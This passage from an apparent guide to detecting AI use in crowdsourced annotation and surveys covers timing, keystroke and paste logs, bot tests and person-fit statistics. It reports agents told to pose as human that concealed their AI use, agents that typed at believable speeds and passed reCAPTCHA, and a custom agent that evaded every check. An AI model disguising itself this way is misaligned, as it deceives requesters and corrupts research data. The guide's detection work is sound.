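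If many workers already use AI, however, their times will distort the model's estimate of normal response times. In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) avoided a similar problem by estimating the model on one sample of candidates and applying it to another from late in the exam's use, when questions might have leaked. They flagged 2 of 1,172 candidates in one exam and found no sign of leaked questions in a second. A requester could estimate normal times from workers it had watched in person, or from records that predate chatbots.

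### How long it takes to consult a chatbot

A candidate who has memorized a leaked question can answer it immediately, so a quick correct answer to a difficult question looks suspicious. *Test Security*, from LSAC, the organization behind the US law school admission test, uses this as an example of aberrant behavior. A worker who uses a chatbot needs time to get the answer. Suppose the worker in the earlier example does this and submits after 70 seconds. The logarithm of 70 is about 4.25, so z is about +0.9. Roughly 18% of honest answers would be even slower, so the check doesn't flag the chatbot's answer.

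One randomized study supports the idea that asking a chatbot can take longer than answering unaided. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o as an Educational Support Tool*, dental students took a 25-question test on treating dental injuries, using a chatbot, a textbook, an app or no aid. Students with no aid scored lowest and finished fastest, taking significantly less time than the chatbot group. But these students were allowed to use the chatbot, and unlike paid workers, they couldn't earn more by finishing early.

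The evidence from paid workers is harder to interpret. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI users took a median of 606 seconds to complete the survey, compared with 372 seconds for other respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's rates imply that about 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, while nearly everyone else was on Prolific, so differences between the platforms could explain the gap more than AI use does.

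Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in submissions that took longer, after adjusting for pay, the worker's general use of ChatGPT and several other factors. They compared submissions to different studies, so the result doesn't show whether workers who used AI were slower than others on the same study. Workers may be more tempted to seek help in long studies, and a message to ChatGPT is also more likely to fall within a longer study.

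These findings at least count against assuming that AI users finish early. A requester who screened out only the fastest workers in *A Penny for Your Prompts* would have kept many AI users.

Written answers are different, because AI saves the worker from typing them. A 100-word critique takes more than two minutes to type at 260 characters a minute, a common estimate of average typing speed. Copying one from a chatbot might take 40 seconds. This probably explains why workers who admitted using AI in the 2023 summarizing experiment finished sooner than the others.

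For text, the useful measure is length divided by time. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of how people make choices, looked more closely at participants who produced more than 4.3 characters per second, including reading time. Some of their answers looked AI-generated, with several neatly structured paragraphs and little variation between questions. Many others were short answers from people who had worked quickly.

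It is unsurprising that there are so many false alarms, since 4.3 characters a second is just the average typing speed, and a good typist who reads quickly will exceed it. The 100-word critique that arrives in 40 seconds is stronger evidence of AI use, because it implies about 15 characters a second, which hardly anyone can type. But the worker may still have written the text in another program and pasted it in.

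The researchers who named fast completion as a sign of AI use were discussing written answers, where speed is a more reasonable sign than it would be for clicks. But we can't tell from their reports how well it works, because if they identified AI use partly by its speed, they would have missed workers who used AI and took their time.

Browser agents don't have to be fast either. The custom-built agent that evaded every test in the study by Zhang and colleagues was far slower than the people who took the same survey, so a minimum time would not have stopped it. Anyone who builds a faster agent can tell it to wait before submitting.

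### Whether longer items still take longer

The time a worker spends on each item may reveal more than the total time. Honest people tend to slow down on the same items. Van der Linden compared two students, picked arbitrarily from a large dataset, answering the same 15 questions. One took nearly twice as long overall, yet their times on the individual questions had a correlation of 0.89. Someone who sends every item to a chatbot spends the time copying and waiting, and that time should depend less on the length of the item.

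Suppose a worker labels 20 items and spends 40 seconds on each. Half the items are short, with a time demand of 2.5, and half are long, with a time demand of 4.5. A worker of average speed would typically spend 12 seconds on a short item and 90 on a long one. With a σ of 0.5, 40 seconds gives a z of about +2 on the short items and −2 on the long ones, so a cutoff of −2.6 flags none of them.

The requester can easily see the pattern by plotting log time against time demand. Under the model, an honest worker's plot has a slope of 1, though random variation would put the measured slope between about 0.8 and 1.2 in most batches like this one. The worker who always takes 40 seconds has a slope of zero.

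This check needs items of very different lengths. If the time demands of the 20 items had a standard deviation of only 0.2, instead of 1.0 as in the example, honest workers' slopes would commonly range from about −0.1 to 2.1, so a slope of zero would not be unusual. More items would help, but the method will never work well for a job made up of near-identical comments.

Time demand also differs from difficulty. A short sarcastic comment can be quick to read but hard to label. Van der Linden reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.65 between difficulty and time demand on three tests, but −0.33 on the quantitative part of the GMAT, the business school admission test, where harder questions tended to take less time. A requester that expects hard items to be slow could suspect honest workers who answer them quickly.

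*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) used a check of this kind on a whole group. Participants took 15.0 seconds on average to respond in simple dialogues and 27.6 seconds in complex ones. They also took longer over longer answers. The paper treats both patterns as consistent with real human effort, and argues that AI use would have made the times for simple and complex dialogues more alike. That is plausible, but the experimenters did not have anyone use an AI to find out. (*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* reports the same correlation between time and length for one experiment, to three decimal places, so the two papers probably share data.)

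Group averages can also hide a minority of AI users. If 90% of participants took 15 seconds over simple dialogues and 28 over complex ones, while the other 10% used an AI and took 20 seconds over both, the averages would be 15.5 and 27.2, too close to 15 and 28 for anyone to notice. The link between response time and answer length is no better as a safeguard, because a chatbot also takes longer to write a long answer, and the worker takes longer to read it.

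Nobody appears to have published slopes for individual workers known to have pasted from a chatbot. In a simple experiment, some workers would label a mixed batch unaided while others relayed every item to an AI, and researchers would compare how their times change with length. Until someone runs it, a flat slope is only a reason to look at a worker more closely.

Other checks use only the response times, not the content of the items. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, proposed three such checks for reaction-time experiments. Human times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more in conditions where people are slower, and resemble the times just before them. The times of several of their 39 Prolific participants lacked one or more of these features.

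However, the researchers compared these people with simulated bots, whose response times they drew independently from a normal distribution. A real agent has to wait for a model and a network, so its delays may well have a long tail too.

### Ordinary reasons for odd times

Recorded response times usually include any breaks a worker takes. Sehgal and colleagues excluded submissions that lasted more than two hours, partly to limit the influence of abandoned sessions. They also gave the model that labeled the conversations a count of the other Prolific studies each worker had open, since a person can have several in progress at once. The time recorded for one task may then include work on another.

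Practice makes people faster. On a US accounting exam that presented questions in random order, van der Linden and colleagues found a warm-up effect of at most 1.3 seconds on questions that took about a minute. Annotators with a long rulebook to learn may speed up much more. The LNIRT program can account for this by letting a person's speed change during the work.

When several questions are about the same document, some people read it all before the first question, while others return to it for each one. Van der Linden warns that the model can't accommodate such differences in strategy. A worker who reads everything first will seem slow on the first question and suspiciously fast on the rest.

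Assistive technology can lengthen or shorten response times. A person who uses a screen reader may take longer to get through a page, and one who dictates may produce text faster than most people type. FSBPT, the federation of US physical therapy licensing boards, warns that illness, fatigue and medication can also make an honest candidate's answers resemble fraud.

Response times also depend on how the job pays. Workers paid per task gain by hurrying, with or without an AI, while a worker paid by the hour has no such incentive and may get an answer from a chatbot in a minute, then leave the page open for another ten. Fast workers can also be good workers. Across the tests of knowledge and skill that van der Linden reviews, the correlation between speed and ability ranges from −0.65 to 0.30, so on some tests the faster candidates tended to be more able.

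A requester might try to exclude breaks and time in other tabs by counting only the time when the task was in view. If the worker who took 70 seconds to answer spent 55 of them in another window, only 15 would remain, and z would fall from +0.9 to about −2.2. The answer would then look unusually fast, whether the worker had spent those 55 seconds using AI, checking a fact or replying to a message.

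## Recording keystrokes, pasting and browser activity

A task page can record what a worker does before leaving for another window and after coming back, but not what the worker does in that window. If the worker copies the question, leaves, and pastes in 80 words after returning, the answer very likely came from outside the page.

Requesters collect these records with JavaScript, code that a web page runs in the visitor's browser. A script can log each key the worker presses, any text they copy or paste, their mouse movements and clicks, and each time they leave the window. The server also receives the worker's IP address, which identifies their internet connection and gives a rough location.

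The script can't record activity outside the page, so a visit to a chatbot looks the same as a visit to a dictionary. A worker who photographs the screen with a phone and types in the chatbot's answer never leaves the window.

### Two rules for suspicious pasting

The rates of 8% on Prolific and 84% on MTurk from *A Penny for Your Prompts* rest mainly on records of copying and pasting. Zane Xu and Nathan Malkin paid 250 people in the US to answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions about drones and privacy. The ordinary survey took about five minutes and paid $1.25. They ran it on both platforms and also tried three variations:

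| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Twice as long, for twice the pay | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| With a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Ordinary | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| With copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The three Prolific figures amount to four people, one and none, so the differences between them could easily be chance.

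In the four versions that allowed pasting, about 31% of people copied or pasted something at least once, so a single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore wrote two stricter rules. The first flags anyone who both copies text from the survey and pastes text from outside it, counting only passages of ten words or more. It doesn't flag people who copy their own draft into a grammar checker, because they haven't copied the survey's text, or people who paste a phrase from the question into their answer, because that text didn't come from outside.

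The second rule flags anyone who pastes at least once for every open-ended question. It is meant to catch workers who give a chatbot a screenshot instead of copying the question, but still paste in its answer. The pasted text itself can also be evidence of AI use. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface, and deleted it before submitting.

The study also counted anyone who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, while 19 people on the ordinary MTurk survey did, but the pasting rules had already caught 17 of them.

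Both rules depend on text coming back into the page, which limits their use in annotation. A worker who copies two replies into a chatbot and clicks the one it rates higher pastes nothing back into the page. The requester would see the copying and the time spent in another window. If the worker used a screenshot, the requester might see only the time in another window, which could have many explanations.

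The rules' accuracy is also unclear. Xu and Malkin wrote them after inspecting everyone's records by hand, and then found that the rules and the admissions together flagged everyone the inspection had led them to suspect. That match doesn't show that their suspicions were right. They had tried to get cases where AI use was known by having 88 student volunteers take a survey with or without AI, but the students behaved too differently from paid workers to be much use. For instance, they didn't browse other sites during the survey, and some pasted in several paragraphs without shortening them.

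### Window switches, mouse clicks and odd answers

Leaving the page is weak evidence on its own. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who switched away at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. The result matched their main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched for 76.9%. The F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false flags and is 1 for a perfect rule, was only .545. The 79.9% match and the F1 score together imply that the rule caught 24 of the 46 suspects and flagged 18 of the other 153 people.

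Mouse clicks did not help distinguish suspects from other respondents. Suspects averaged 71.8 clicks over the survey and everyone else averaged 69.1, as one might expect when a person is operating the page in both cases.

Two short attention-check questions were more informative. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspects answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others answered "round" or "circle". Suspects also gave longer answers, and 41% used more than one word for the shape of the ball, compared with 6% of the others.

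Naming a scientist is good evidence against a worker because very few other workers did it, although it would miss two-thirds of the suspects. "Sphere" is much weaker evidence because plenty of people might say it. The names chatbots give most often will change as developers release new models, so a requester would need to try the questions on current chatbots first.

Network addresses distinguished the platforms more clearly than they distinguished individual workers. On the ordinary MTurk survey, 40.8% of participants had an address whose first three parts, out of four, matched another participant's, which can happen when people use the same local network. Nobody on Prolific did. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) examined two other MTurk studies and concluded that between 33% and 56.4% of the accounts were probably "puppets", meaning that one person operated several of them by hand.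 Someone running several accounts has an obvious use for a chatbot, but students in one dormitory or employees in one office can also share an address.

Disabling copy and paste had mixed results. The rate of suspected AI use on MTurk was far lower with pasting disabled, but the two rates aren't comparable because the researchers could no longer use their pasting rules and had to judge each response individually. 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about policies on combining data. Keystroke records were missing for another 13.7%, which suggests that they had switched off or altered the script. Even with pasting disabled, one response included 72 words on the pleasure of dining with the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace.

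Veselovsky and colleagues found a more encouraging effect in their earlier experiment on Prolific, so the worse result on MTurk may be partly due to its workers. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording when workers use it, which suits a requester who mainly wants to detect AI use.

### Counting keystrokes

A person who types a 400-character answer normally presses at least 400 keys, and more if they correct mistakes. If the script records only 30, most of the text arrived some other way. The tool in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged any participant who pasted text or pressed suspiciously few keys for the length of their answer. Asher and colleagues then compared each flagged participant's recorded keys with the final answer to decide whether that person could have typed it. Their estimate of about 9% counts the people who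 could not have typed their answers.

This second step makes the evidence unusually solid, because a reader can check it without judging whether the text looks AI-written. It shows that the worker didn't type the text into the page, but not where the text came from, so the paper describes the responses as consistent with AI assistance or some other form of outsourcing.

The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, by contrast, only 67% of suspects passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of everyone else. Current chatbots answer that question correctly, so these suspects had probably pasted the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. As with completion times, the difference may reflect MTurk more than AI use. A requester can't reliably detect delegation from either good or poor work.

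Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*, a website for comparing survey platforms, counts an answer as typed by a person only if it involves at least one keystroke, no pasting, and no jump of more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. These rules also catch text that a worker drags into the box or that a program inserts. A separate check requires the median gap between keystrokes to be longer than 75 milliseconds. Few honest typists should fail this check, because a 75-millisecond gap means about 13 characters a second, roughly three times the average typing speed.

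None of these checks will catch someone who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and types it in. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would bother, because retyping saves no time. That is probably true for a sentence about drones, but a contractor who has to explain what is wrong with a long technical answer might retype 100 words to avoid the thinking.

Retyped text might still look different in the keystroke record, because people who compose as they write tend to pause, delete and go back, while people who copy from a screen tend to type more steadily. Researchers are training classifiers on these patterns, mostly to detect cheating by students. One of them, Kumar, says in a Bucknell University article that keystroke timing is far harder to imitate than other evidence, but that the method isn't ready to decide cases by itself.

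Prolific's tool for detecting AI help with written answers examines more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and switching tabs (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). In the company's tests, it had a false positive rate of 0.6%, and 98.7% of its flags were correct.

The second figure, 98.7%, depends on how many people in the test used AI. For both figures to hold, at least 31% of them must have used it, even if the check caught every case. If only 1% of answers involved AI, and the check had the same false positive rate and perfect sensitivity, about 37% of its flags would be wrong. A requester should therefore ignore the 98.7% and use the false positive rate with its own estimate of the base rate.

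### What browser agents leave behind

Browser agents enter text in different ways. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran the agents of Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 90 times each on three versions of their survey. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the page recorded it as it would a person pasting, and it got stuck whenever pasting was disabled. Claude's agent filled the box without producing paste events or keystrokes. A person typing would have produced keystrokes, so their absence was a sign of an agent.

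The agents also refused the survey or disclosed that they were AIs surprisingly often. Gemini's agent refused to complete it in all 90 runs. Claude's completed it 35 times and disclosed that it was an AI in 34 of them, while Perplexity's completed it 28 times and disclosed this in 27. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude's agent refused every time and Perplexity's completed only 7 of 30 runs. A question about AI use is easy to add, and these results suggest it may catch more agents than people.

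That honesty is fragile, however. Rilla and colleagues told nine agents to present themselves as human and ran each one 40 times in January and February 2026. Only one, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, regularly admitted to using AI, and it did so in just 40% of runs. The nine also left very different records:

| Agent | Runs with an attempt to paste | Runs that reCAPTCHA scored as a likely bot | Typical time to fill in a short text box |
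|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 100% | 0% | 5.3 seconds |
| GPT Agent | 100% | 60% | 6.9 seconds |
| Browser Use | 0% | 100% | 0.4 seconds |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 0% | 100% | 0.1 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 3.4 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 3.3 seconds |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0% | 30% | 3.1 seconds |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0% | 10% | 3.2 seconds |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 0% | 8% | 3.3 seconds |

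reCAPTCHA is a Google service that scores each visit from 0, a likely bot, to 1, a likely human. Between them, pasting and a reCAPTCHA score of 0.5 or less exposed four of the nine agents on every run. The other five ran through a free browser extension, typed at a believable pace and usually passed both checks. Only an instruction hidden in the page caught those five every time. Cloudflare, a commercial service that screens web traffic for bots, stopped none of the nine, although it had blocked another agent during the pilot.

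### Checks that separate agents from people

Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, do little to detect AI agents. Westwood's 2025 agent passed 99.8% of them. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small, freely available models, running on a machine with 20 GB of graphics memory, passed every attention check embedded in the survey's pages.

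Before Prolific relied on its check for agents, it tested that check against six alternatives. The results, which Gordon reports, come from the same 125 agent runs and roughly as many human ones:

| Check | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check for automated browsing | 100% | 0% |
| Three visual puzzles | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA, flagging scores below 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
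| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

reCAPTCHA did far better here than with most of the agents that Rilla and colleagues ran, and the threshold explains at least part of the difference. Agents in Prolific's test scored 0.69 on average. A score of 0.69 fails when the cutoff is 0.9 but passes when it is 0.5. Raising the cutoff catches more agents at the cost of flagging more people.

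Mouse movement worked well for detecting agents, although mouse clicks had been useless for detecting people who paste. People made an average of 85 movements per page, while most agents made only 6 to 10. Someone who pastes from a chatbot moves the mouse like anyone else, so this check helps only against agents. Gordon warns that the thresholds probably need resetting for every survey, because longer pages involve more movement.

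Prolific's own check got a perfect score on 125 agent runs and 124 people, which is impressive but weaker evidence than it seems. The 125 runs were 25 repetitions of five agents, so they give little evidence of how well the check would detect a sixth agent. A check that wrongly flagged 24 of every 1,000 honest workers would still flag none of 124 about one time in 20. The people in the test also had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, and newcomers or users of unusual browsers might be wrongly flagged more often.

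Visual tests rely on the limits of AI vision. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* calls such questions cognitive traps and recommends them for agents that work from screenshots, because these agents receive the same image as a person but process it differently. Prolific's test used three of these questions, including altered versions of well-known optical illusions. No agent passed all three, but the questions also flagged 29% of the people, so the set is unsuitable for rejecting anyone's work.

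A video can be easier for people. One check on the Survey Data Quality Lab site plays a short clip of four numbers, shown one after another, and asks the respondent to type them. An agent that only looks at the page now and then could miss some. The site builds on *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, in which Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. They found high-quality data on some platforms but not others, and recommend running a first study to find reliable participants, then opening the main study only to them. This would suit annotation, where the same people often work for months, though someone who passes the first stage can still start delegating to AI later.

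*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) presents a test that hides a number in a moving pattern of random black and white dots. The number has the same texture as its background, so it is invisible in any single frame, but people see it without effort because it moves differently from the background. Of 182 managers on Prolific, 181 typed the right number, taking an average of 10.7 seconds including the instructions. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models at the time, each failed all ten attempts, and explaining the trick didn't help.

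That comparison used a single hidden number and only two models, which it tested as chatbots receiving a video rather than as agents completing a survey. Bleeker and Gotsch also acknowledge that a specialized program might recover the number by comparing frames. The owner of an agent can also take over for ten seconds and solve the puzzle. A worker who pastes from a chatbot will pass as easily as an honest one, because both can see the screen.

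All of these results will date quickly. Both companies whose models failed the moving-dot test have since released stronger ones, and a software update could change how any agent types or moves the mouse. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that things were changing too fast to predict online sampling confidently even a couple of months ahead. CloudResearch reports 100% accuracy from mouse movement and timing, but only "under current conditions". It also promotes a $50,000 contest, run by MIT, to build an agent that evades detection. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used tests that had separated three agents from verified people, but the expert's custom-built agent passed them all.

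Before relying on a published error rate, a requester should run current agents through its own task and watch some people do the same task in person. It should repeat these tests whenever a major agent changes. Otherwise, a drop in flags could mean either that fewer workers are using agents or that the agents have become harder to detect.

### Consent, and innocent reasons for pasting

Logging what people type is intrusive because it can capture text they delete before submitting or a private message they paste by accident. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record network addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements, and they paid everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. Such a warning may also discourage some people from using AI, which is a problem only if the requester is trying to measure how common AI use is.

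WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises that data about the pattern of input, without its content, are usually enough. A requester could store the number of keystrokes, their timing and the length of each paste, but would lose some of its best evidence. These data would not have revealed the "Ask ChatGPT" label, because the participant had deleted it from the answer. One compromise is to keep pasted text only for the answer boxes and delete it when the dispute period ends.

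As a last resort, Xu and Malkin suggest having participants record their screens, and they would like platforms to offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Both are much more invasive than logging keystrokes, and neither would reveal a worker using AI on a phone.

Honest workers also paste text. Some write in another program because they have lost work to a web form that timed out, and some bring in notes from an earlier task or use a translation tool to correct their English. Xu and Malkin consider drafting elsewhere uncommon and suggest telling participants not to do it. That is reasonable for a survey with answers of about a dozen words, but much less so for a peer review or a long critique, which many careful people would never write in a browser.

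Some checks can wrongly flag people who use assistive technology. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence without any keystrokes, which would break the rule against sudden jumps in length, and any tool that counts keystrokes could flag it. People who navigate by keyboard, as many screen-reader users do, may never move the mouse and so fail the Survey Data Quality Lab check that requires at least one movement. Blind workers can't do the moving-dot test. It may be dangerous for people with photosensitive epilepsy, so Bleeker and Gotsch advise showing a warning first.

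A requester can reduce these errors by asking workers before they start whether they dictate, use a screen reader or draft elsewhere, and by offering an alternative to any visual test. For long written work, it could also provide an editor that saves successive versions, so that a worker who writes slowly over several sittings has a record of it.

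## Checking whether a worker's answers follow a human pattern

A worker who photographs each item with a phone and clicks the chatbot's choice leaves almost nothing in the browser record, but the requester still has the answers. People tend to find the same items easy and the same items hard. If a chatbot does badly on different items, a worker who relays its answers may miss items that nearly everyone gets right and correctly answer items that most people get wrong. Exam publishers use person-fit statistics to look for such patterns.

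### Difficulty, ability and the chance of a right answer

The best-known person-fit statistics start from item response theory, a family of models that place people and test items on one scale. Each item has a difficulty and each person has an ability, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In the two-parameter version:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The Rasch model is a simpler version with the same discrimination for every item. Albers, Meijer and Tendeiro (2016), in *Derivation and Applicability of Asymptotic Results for Multiple Subtests Person-Fit Statistics*, also give a three-parameter version, which sets a minimum chance for each item because people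 can guess.

An analyst estimates the difficulties and discriminations from many people's answers, and then estimates each person's ability. The model assumes that a person's answers are independent of each other once we know their ability, so the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

Suppose a worker of ability 0 answers five items, each with a discrimination of 1, and the items' difficulties are about −2.2, −1.4, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.4. The worker's chances of answering them correctly are then .9, .8, .6, .4 and .2, which add up to an expected score of 2.9. If the worker misses the first two items and gets the last three right, the score of 3 is close to the expected score, but the probability of this pattern is only .1 × .2 × .6 × .4 × .2, or about 1 in 1,000. The most likely pattern, with the first three right and the last two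 wrong, has a probability of about 1 in 5.

### Calculating lz

A pattern's probability is not a usable score by itself, because even typical answers to a long test form a very improbable pattern. Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984) dealt with this problem in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*. They wanted to find exam scores that misrepresent a candidate's ability, for instance because the candidate copied from someone much more able, marked a run of answers one line too high, or read easy questions too creatively.

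They started from the logarithm of the pattern's probability, known as the log-likelihood. On 85 verbal questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, it averaged about −36 for the least able candidates and about −42 for somewhat abler ones. A value of −42 could therefore be typical for one person and low for another. To put everyone on the same footing, Drasgow and colleagues subtracted the value the model predicts for someone of that ability and divided by the standard deviation. The result is lz, which most researchers cite from the journal version of 1985:

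l₀ = Σ [x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)]

E = Σ [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

V = Σ p(1 − p) [log(p / (1 − p))]²

lz = (l₀ − E) / √V

Each sum runs over the items. x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the person's chance of getting that item right. An item adds log p to l₀ with probability p, and log(1 − p) otherwise, so E is the sum of each item's average of these two values, weighted by probability. A quantity that takes one of two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, has a variance of p(1 − p) times the square of their difference, which here is log(p / (1 − p)). Because the answers are independent, V is the sum of the items' variances.

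For the five items in the example:

| Chance of success | Answer | Part of l₀ | Part of E | Part of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | Wrong | −2.30 | −0.33 | 0.43 |
| .8 | Wrong | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| .6 | Right | −0.51 | −0.67 | 0.04 |
| .4 | Right | −0.92 | −0.67 | 0.04 |
| .2 | Right | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| Total | | −6.95 | −2.67 | 1.13 |

lz is then (−6.95 + 2.67) / √1.13, or about −4.0. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from missing the easiest item, and the two middling items hardly matter.

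### Why five items are too few

If lz followed a normal distribution, an honest worker would score −4.0 or lower about once in 35,000 times. But five items allow only 32 patterns, and the three that are at least as improbable as this one have a combined probability of 0.00256, or about 1 in 390. The normal approximation therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of about 90. The distribution is also lopsided, ranging from −4.4 for the least likely pattern to only +1.0 for the most likely.

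A second problem is that the example treats the worker's ability as known. But the analyst has to estimate it from the same answers, usually by choosing the ability that makes them most probable, so odd patterns look less odd than they are. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, explain that estimating ability shrinks the spread of lz and makes the test too lenient, while having few items produces a long tail of low values and too many false flags, especially at strict cutoffs.

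In 2001 Snijders published a correction to lz that accounts for ability being estimated. The numerator of lz is a weighted sum of the differences between a person's answers and the model's predictions, with log(p / (1 − p)) as the weight. Snijders adjusted the weights so that a small error in the estimated ability no longer shifts the sum, then recalculated the variance. In simulations by Albers and colleagues with 40 items measuring a single ability, ordinary lz had a standard deviation of 0.85 instead of 1. The corrected version's was 1.00, and a cutoff meant to flag 5% of normal test-takers flagged 5.4%.

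Snijders expected about 15 items to be enough for the normal approximation. That may be enough for a 5% cutoff, but Gorney and colleagues warn that the corrected statistic still flags too many people at cutoffs like 1%, and they offer further corrections for its lopsided distribution. A requester can also simulate thousands of honest workers on its own items and count how many score as low as the real worker. This takes more computing but doesn't assume a normal distribution.

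### Comparing 36 indices

Some indices don't need the formula for p. The oldest, G, is the number of pairs of items in which someone missed the easier item and solved the harder one, where the easier item is the one more people get right. The worker in the example missed two items and solved three harder ones, which makes six such pairs, the most possible with a score of 3. Dividing G by that maximum gives G*, which is 1 for this worker. Another index, U3, also ranges from 0 for a perfectly ordered pattern to 1 for a fully reversed one, and ZU3 is its standardized form.

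In 2003 George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics across short, medium and long tests, five kinds of aberrant test-taker, including cheats, and different shares of aberrant test-takers. Linacre (2012), in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, quotes his main finding that an index called HT performed best overall and was among the best for every kind of test-taker and test length. HT measures how closely one person's pattern of right and wrong answers moves with everyone else's. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random answers give a value near 0. Karabatsos found that a cutoff of .22 worked best, but Linacre suggests that each dataset may need a simulation to find its own cutoff.

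HT requires everyone to answer every item, which rarely happens in annotation. The comparison also predates chatbots by almost two decades, so the cheaters in it were people with access to some right answers, whereas an AI makes mistakes of its own.

### What happens when chatbots take the test

Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson were probably the first researchers to try this on AI, using multiple-choice chemistry exams. Hanson says in Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed detecting AI on such exams before. Their study used one measure of fit and one old model, ChatGPT 3.5.

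In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each take two tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the other was a set of 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 candidates. The researchers mixed each chatbot's 20 records with 380 human ones, so that AI made up 5% of the data, and calculated G, G*, U3 and ZU3 for each record. The chatbots' answer patterns were more unusual than the humans' in all 24 comparisons, and chance could not plausibly explain any of the differences.

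The paper shows that the groups differ, but it gives no sensitivity or false positive rate, so it doesn't establish how well the method identifies individuals. A rough calculation from its test statistics suggests that on the chemistry test, a random chatbot record looked more unusual than a random student's at least about 94% of the time. On the entrance exam, the figure was between 79% and 89%, depending on the chatbot and the index, and about 86% for ChatGPT-4o with the G index. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of candidates would catch only about a fifth of the ChatGPT-4o records with that index.

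The method also became less effective as the share of AI records grew. When AI made up 10% of the records, nearly all the differences remained significant, but at 25% most did not. These indices use everyone's answers to decide which items are easy, so with enough chatbot records in the data, the chatbot's pattern starts to look normal. The 25% test also used fewer human records (60 instead of 380), but that doesn't fully explain the result, since a gap as wide as before would still have been highly significant. Some estimates of AI use on MTurk are well above 25%.

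The remedy is to estimate difficulty from people the requester has good reason to trust, much as Qian and colleagues estimated normal response times from a separate group of candidates. If there is no such group, the analyst can clean the data in rounds. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz for the Detection of Aberrant Responses* proposes a procedure of this general kind, because aberrant answers distort the estimates that lz relies on.

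A later study of the same two exams shows what these indices were probably detecting. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, pooled the three chatbots with newer versions of each and compared them with people who did equally well on the rest of the test. On a chemistry question about particles in solution, 92% of students were right, compared with 48% of chatbot records. On another, about the conservation of matter, 48% of students were right, compared with 98% of chatbot records. Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions that required applying formal rules, and badly on those that depended on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

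A requester could search its own items for such contrasts, but ordinary annotation would lack some of them. For example, a batch of text comments has no diagrams, so an AI's pattern of right and wrong answers may be closer to a person's than it was in chemistry.

### Answers that are too orderly or too good

A person-fit check usually looks for misfit (answers more erratic than the statistical model predicts), but AI can also produce overfit (answers that are too predictable). Researchers who use the Rasch model often measure both with a statistic called infit, which has an expected value of 1. An infit of 1.2 means 20% more variation than the model predicts, and 0.8 means 20% less (*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, 2026).

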